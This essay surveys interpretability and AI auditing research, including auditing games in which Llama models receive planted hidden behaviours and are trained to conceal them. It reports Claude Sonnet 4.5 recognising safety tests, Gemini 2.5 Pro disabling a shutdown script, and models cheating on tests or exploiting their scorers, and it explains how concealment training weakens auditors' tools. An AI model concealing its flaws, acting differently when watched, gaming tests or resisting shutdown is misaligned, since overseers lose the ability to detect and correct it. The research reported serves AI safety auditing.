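In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda described how his team now chooses its projects. The team starts with a distant goal, such as preventing future models from recognising safety tests. It then picks a proxy task, a related problem that researchers can measure on today's models, and tries simple methods before complicated ones. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they check whether their findings help with some objective task.

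Nanda's leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it was much better than earlier models at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Nanda emphasises that attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks contributed nothing to this result.

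The 8% figure depends on what the researchers subtracted. If that direction also carried something related to good behaviour, removing it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda's team thinks this is unlikely but important to check.

Sometimes the simplest method does not involve a model's internals. Nanda's team studied a setting in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, which looked like resistance to human control. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

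The team moved towards this approach partly because its results with sparse autoencoders were disappointing, although Nanda still considers the autoencoders good at suggesting unexpected explanations.

### What success on a proxy shows

Joshi and colleagues object that the pragmatic approach assumes what it tries to avoid. Success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which a method would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal.

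Suppose every test prompt sounds fictional and every real prompt sounds ordinary. One direction in the model's activations represents "this is a test" and another represents "this is fiction". Subtracting either one might make the model behave as it would with real users, so researchers can't tell from the proxy task which direction they have found. If they have found the fiction direction, subtracting it will no longer have any effect once someone writes more realistic tests.

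Joshi and colleagues propose working out in advance what the data can identify. Their example is sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. The method provably recovers these concepts, apart from their order and scale, if the pairs vary them in enough different ways. If sentiment and topic always change together, it can only recover a mixture of the two. Researchers therefore know to check how the concepts vary across their pairs.

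The objection is weaker when the new cases resemble the tested ones, because accuracy on held-out examples is then a good guide even without a theory of why the tool works. It is much stronger for future models, which are the ones Nanda's team ultimately cares about. But the guarantees that Joshi and colleagues recommend also depend on assumptions that nobody can check on models that don't exist yet. Until then, pragmatists can rule out some of the competing explanations by testing each tool on several proxies.

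### Useful instruments and true descriptions

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether a successful theory has to be true. Realists hold that good theories describe what is really there. Instrumentalists ask only that a theory serve its purpose, such as prediction. On Bas van Fraassen's related view, constructive empiricism, scientists can accept a theory because it gets the observable facts right, without believing its claims about unobservable ones.

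In interpretability, a realist uses "deception feature" to mean something the model itself computes with, while an instrumentalist uses it to mean a direction that helps people predict and control deception. Joshi and colleagues think many papers make the realist claim but provide evidence only for the instrumentalist one. They cite a 2021 study in which the accuracy of a probe for a property did not correlate with how much the model's performance depended on that property.

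Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a realist standard called explanatory faithfulness, which measures how closely an explanation's intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. An explanation that correctly predicts the model's outputs but reaches them by different steps would fail this standard. But they accept that the right level of precision depends on the explanation's purpose. Monitoring or steering a model may require much less precision than guaranteeing that it is safe.

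Joshi and colleagues prefer a position between the two, structural realism, the view that science discovers relations rather than the ultimate nature of things. Two maps can use different coordinates and still give all the same distances. Similarly, if two descriptions of a network give the same predictions under every intervention researchers can make, they gain nothing by arguing about which one contains the real features.

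The philosopher James Woodward, whose work both papers cite, offers a more practical standard. He holds that an explanation shows how an outcome would change if we changed something else, and that this relationship must be invariant (stay the same) under some range of interventions. The range can be limited. For example, a spring's extension is proportional to the weight hanging from it only until the weight is heavy enough to deform the spring.

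On this view, understanding comes in degrees. A probe that has only been shown to be accurate on one dataset provides almost none, because nobody has changed anything in the model to see the effect. The direction that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 provides a little more. The account of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku provides considerably more, because it predicts the effects of several kinds of change.

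Woodward's account also suggests that people can rely on a tool without fully understanding it, but that they must know something about where it stops working. A shopkeeper with a spring scale does not need a theory of steel, but does need to know the heaviest load the scale can weigh. Researchers can currently learn the limits of most interpretability tools only by experiment.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

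One way to run such experiments is an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other groups try to work out what it is. These games test whether a method works when rerun on an unfamiliar model, even if particular features or circuits do not carry over.

Anthropic published an early example in March 2025, using a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective. According to Amodei, some of the teams used interpretability tools productively. But four teams are too few to measure how much the tools contributed. Nanda's team also notes that the investigators could search the training data, which contained some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate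 text search.

Human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models then revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to conceal it. The milder version used only examples of good concealment, while the stronger version also penalised responses that revealed the behaviour. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways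 of planting them and two kinds of concealment training gave 56 models.

The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right, and the researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

The most successful tools did not use the model's internals. One has the model continue plain text instead of answering as an assistant, another has it write the user's next message, and a third makes it begin its reply with preset words. These tools helped only when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them and returned all the results. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the tools did no better than ordinary chat.

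| What the agent had | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and plain-text continuation, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and imitation of the user, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and chosen opening words, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that use a model's internals: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, and activation oracles. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How useful these tools were depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model they were investigating.

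| How the model learned the behaviour | Training to conceal it | Average effect of the internal tools, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Mild | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Mild | Less than 1 either way |
| Documents | Strong | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Strong | −3.8 |

This result supports the warning by Joshi and colleagues about proxies. If the benchmark had included only the models in the first row, it would have shown that internal tools help auditors. All the models have the same behaviours and started from the same Llama model, yet a change in training reversed the conclusion. Testing on several kinds of model exposed the problem without any theory of why it occurs, which counts in favour of the pragmatic approach.

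The success of plain-text continuation also depends on how the model was trained. It succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, probably because these models tend to reproduce the documents that describe their behaviour. Training documents usually won't describe a model's real flaws. On models trained on conversations and strongly trained to conceal their behaviour, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

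### What the internal tools added

In some cases, a tool that uses the model's internals made a large difference. One model had learned from documents to express scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and had been mildly trained to conceal this. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in only 1 of 16 audits of this model. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles raised the number to 14, but two of the tools that do not use internals raised it to 15.

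None of the internal tools helped with another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the model had to write the user's next message, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. This gave the agent the clue it needed in 15 of 16 audits on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

Useful evidence did not always lead the agent to a correct answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only on the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might narrow it, so the results partly reflect the agent's ability.

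Tools could also mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort pursuing them.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports more encouraging results on models trained to keep a secret. On a task called Taboo, an oracle was 21% accurate, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle had trained on very different tasks, so this is good evidence that a method can transfer to new models, although the oracle was still wrong about four times out of five.

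Methods that study only behaviour work best when a model reveals its flaw in words. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an auditing agent on models with planted biases in clinical decisions. When the agent had no tools for examining a model's internals, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Internal tools would be most valuable for models that never mention their flaws, but in AuditBench they did worst on the models trained most strongly to conceal them.

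### The cost of starting again

Methods vary greatly in how much work they take to repeat on each new model. Anthropic found the direction it used on Sonnet 4.5 just by comparing activations on contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders take much more work, and the auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) did not try them because training one for each model would have taken too much time.

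Sheshadri and colleagues avoided training sparse autoencoders by using ones that Goodfire had already trained for the original Llama model. That works for modified copies of a well-known model, but a new model has no ready-made autoencoder. The raw output of the internal tools was also too long and noisy for the agent to use, so the researchers developed several stages of filtering, using 12 of the 56 models to compare designs.

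When researchers repeat an analysis on a new model, they also have to establish that the method works on that model. The AuditBench results show that they cannot assume this even between copies of one model. They could plant known flaws in copies of the new model and check whether the tools find them. This test would be useful as long as the planted flaws resemble the real ones.

### Real models have no answer key

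Planted flaws may not resemble real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that the narrow training used to plant flaws changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's activations. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

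In AuditBench, the agent makes ten guesses, and a judge that knows the answer checks whether any is correct. In a real audit, nobody could tell which guess was right, or whether any was, without investigating all ten. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would report a serious flaw in a model that has none. The false confessions under honesty steering suggest that this could happen often.

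The researchers who tested Sonnet 4.5 had the advantage of studying a real model before its release, but they also had no known correct answers to check their results against. They saw that the model misbehaved more after they subtracted the direction, but they did not know how often it would misbehave when it believed the situation was real.

Counterfactual experiments let researchers check some claims about a model's natural behaviour without planting anything in the model. If an explanation implies that removing one sentence from a prompt would change the model's answer, anyone can remove the sentence and see. *Would this change your answer?* measures a tool by how much better an agent predicts with it than without it. But counterfactual experiments cannot confirm that a model has no hidden objective, because nobody can try every prompt that might bring one out.
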